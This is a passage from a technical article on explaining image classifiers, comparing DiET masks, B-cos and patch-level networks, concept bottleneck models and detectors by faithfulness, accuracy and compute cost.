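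The solution of Bhalla and colleagues is to make the classifier tolerate masking. Their method, DiET, looks for the smallest mask m that leaves the output almost unchanged when a plain colour q replaces everything outside it:

masked image = m · x + (1 − m) · q

DiET starts with a copy of the original network and masks that keep the whole of each image. It shrinks the masks, rounds their values to 0 or 1, and then adjusts the copy so that it gives the same outputs for masked and complete images while still agreeing with the original network. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller masks.

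The table shows how well the explanations overlapped with the planted evidence, where 1 is a perfect match. The digit images had coloured backgrounds, with noise and smaller digits as distractions, and the X-rays all had the patch.

| Explanation | Digits | X-rays with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad, a gradient method that includes the network's bias terms | 0.389 | 0.528 |
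| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

The X-ray result is convincing because moving the patch had already shown that the original network depended on it. DiET also held up much better than the gradient methods when Bhalla and colleagues trained networks to produce meaningless input gradients, so it may suit audits in which the developer has a reason to mislead.

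However, the masks explain the adjusted copy, which may use different evidence from the original network. The two agreed on at least 99.5% of the images in each dataset, far better than the adversarially trained copies discussed earlier. In principle, the copy could learn to read the label from the shape of the mask, the leak that Rong and colleagues found in retraining tests. The theoretical guarantee also excludes redundant evidence and assumes the best possible classifier. A sensible precaution is to apply the masks to the original network with several fills. DiET requires the weights and the full training set, so an outside auditor often can't use it.

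### Networks with built-in explanations

Some networks produce their score in a form that divides exactly among the parts of the input. B-cos networks do this by changing the weighted sum that ordinary layers compute. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, gives the formula

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The weight vector ŵ has length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input x points in the same direction as ŵ. With B = 1, the layer computes an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) gives 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length but gives only 1.8, while an ordinary layer would give 3. The weights have to line up with patterns in the input to produce high scores, so the weights are easier to recognise when displayed.

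For any one image, a B-cos network reduces to a single set of weights W(x), and the explanation is each input value times its weight. *SIC* (2025) defends these contributions as faithful because W(x) is fixed for the image being explained. They do add up to the score, but W(x) changes when the image changes. For example, a B-cos unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2 outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4), and the explanation assigns all of it to the first feature and 0 to the second. Yet setting the second feature to 0 raises the output to 3, so a feature with a contribution of zero can still affect the output.

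An exact sum can also be hard to read. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found severe grid-like distortions in the maps of standard B-cos networks and considered them unsuitable for clinical use. They report that modified versions remove the distortions and still diagnose well.

Patch-level models limit how information moves through the network. An ordinary vision transformer mixes its patches in every layer, so by the end a patch may hold information from anywhere in the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces HiT, a network that blocks this exchange. HiT processes each patch separately, and only a summary vector collects information from them. Because the network never processes that summary further, the summary remains a sum over patches, and applying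 the final classifier to each term gives that patch's contribution to the logit.

HiT's contributions don't predict the effect of removing a patch either, because the removed patch's weight in the summary shifts to the remaining patches. If two patches have values of 4 and 2 and each gets half the weight, they contribute 2 and 1 to a total of 3. Without the first patch, the second gets all the weight and the total is 2, so the total falls by 1, although the first patch's contribution was 2. For both kinds of network, a user who wants to know why one class beat another should subtract one class's contributions from the other's, since a single logit may include a term shared by all classes.

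Jeanneret and colleagues compared the accuracy of these networks on ImageNet with that of DeiT3, an ordinary vision transformer.

| Network | Small version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| HiT | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| B-cos transformer | 69.2% | 74.4% |

The larger HiT was also 5.5 to 7.2 points less accurate than DeiT3 on five image collections covering birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and pets. Much of the loss comes from not letting patches mix. In one version of HiT, letting neighbouring patches mix raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but it also blurred the contributions that make the network interpretable.

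The loss in predictive performance from using a B-cos network varies by task. On graph data such as molecules, *B-cos GNNs* (2026) reports a small average loss, with a tie on one benchmark and a clear gain on another. Developers can also convert an existing network into a B-cos network and fine-tune it. According to *B-cos LM*, this gives explanations as faithful as those of a B-cos network trained from scratch, with much less training.

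HiT's own maps scored 0.57, against 0.49 for Grad-CAM, in a test that restored the highest-ranked regions of ImageNet photographs first. Randomising the weights also changed the maps considerably. Both methods explained the same network, which makes the comparison fairer than most between architectures. The result supports using HiT's maps if someone has already chosen HiT, but it doesn't show that HiT's decisions are easier to understand than those of a more accurate network explained with controlled edits.

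Concept bottleneck models explain a prediction using concepts that people have named, such as "yellow beak" or "fluid around the lung". One part of the network estimates these concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the label from those estimates alone. A user can change a concept's value and see whether the label changes. The second part is easy to inspect when it is a simple linear model. The first part usually isn't easy to inspect, so the estimate for "fluid around the lung" could still depend on a hospital's tag. Someone also has to choose the concepts and, in the basic design, label them in the training images. Bhalla and colleagues note that concept-based models and related designs often lose accuracy because they restrict what the network can learn.

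### Locating an object

A detector, which draws boxes around objects, or a segmentation model, which outlines them pixel by pixel, is usually the best choice for finding a tumour or a bird in an image. Both learn from marked locations, and developers can measure their errors against marks on new images. Even a faithful saliency map may cover only the part of the object that the classifier needs. In Arun and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, dedicated localization networks beat every saliency method.

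The drawback of using a detector is that someone has to mark the training images. A detector also doesn't explain why a separate classifier chose its label, although its boxes can show the user which area to edit when testing the classifier.

### What the methods cost

The runs in this table are for explaining one input. A backward pass usually costs somewhat more than a forward pass.

| Method | Runs per explanation | Work beforehand |
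|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, for comparison | 1 forward, 1 backward | None |
| Chosen edit with a control | 3 forward | Preparing realistic edits |
| Occlusion with 64 squares | 65 forward | Choosing the square size and fill |
| PhaseWin search, 64 regions | About 1,750 forward | Dividing the image into regions |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | About 4,080 forward | Dividing the image into regions |
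| SHAP, as Bilodeau and colleagues ran it on tables | Up to 50,000 forward | Choosing background data |
| Learned mask | 1 forward, plus the masking network | Training the masking network |
| DiET | Many forward and backward, to fit the mask | Adjusting a copy of the classifier |
| B-cos or patch-level network | 1 forward, at most 1 backward | Training or converting the classifier |
| Detector or segmentation model | 1 forward, on a separate model | Marking locations and training |

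The test of the X-ray tag takes 600 forward passes for 200 patients, while a greedy search on the same images would take about 816,000. The search may still be practical for an audit, since forward passes can run in large batches, but it is too slow when an explanation has to appear with every prediction. Built-in explanations are fast enough for that. Their main drawback is that the classifier loses accuracy, which affects every prediction, including those nobody asks to have explained.
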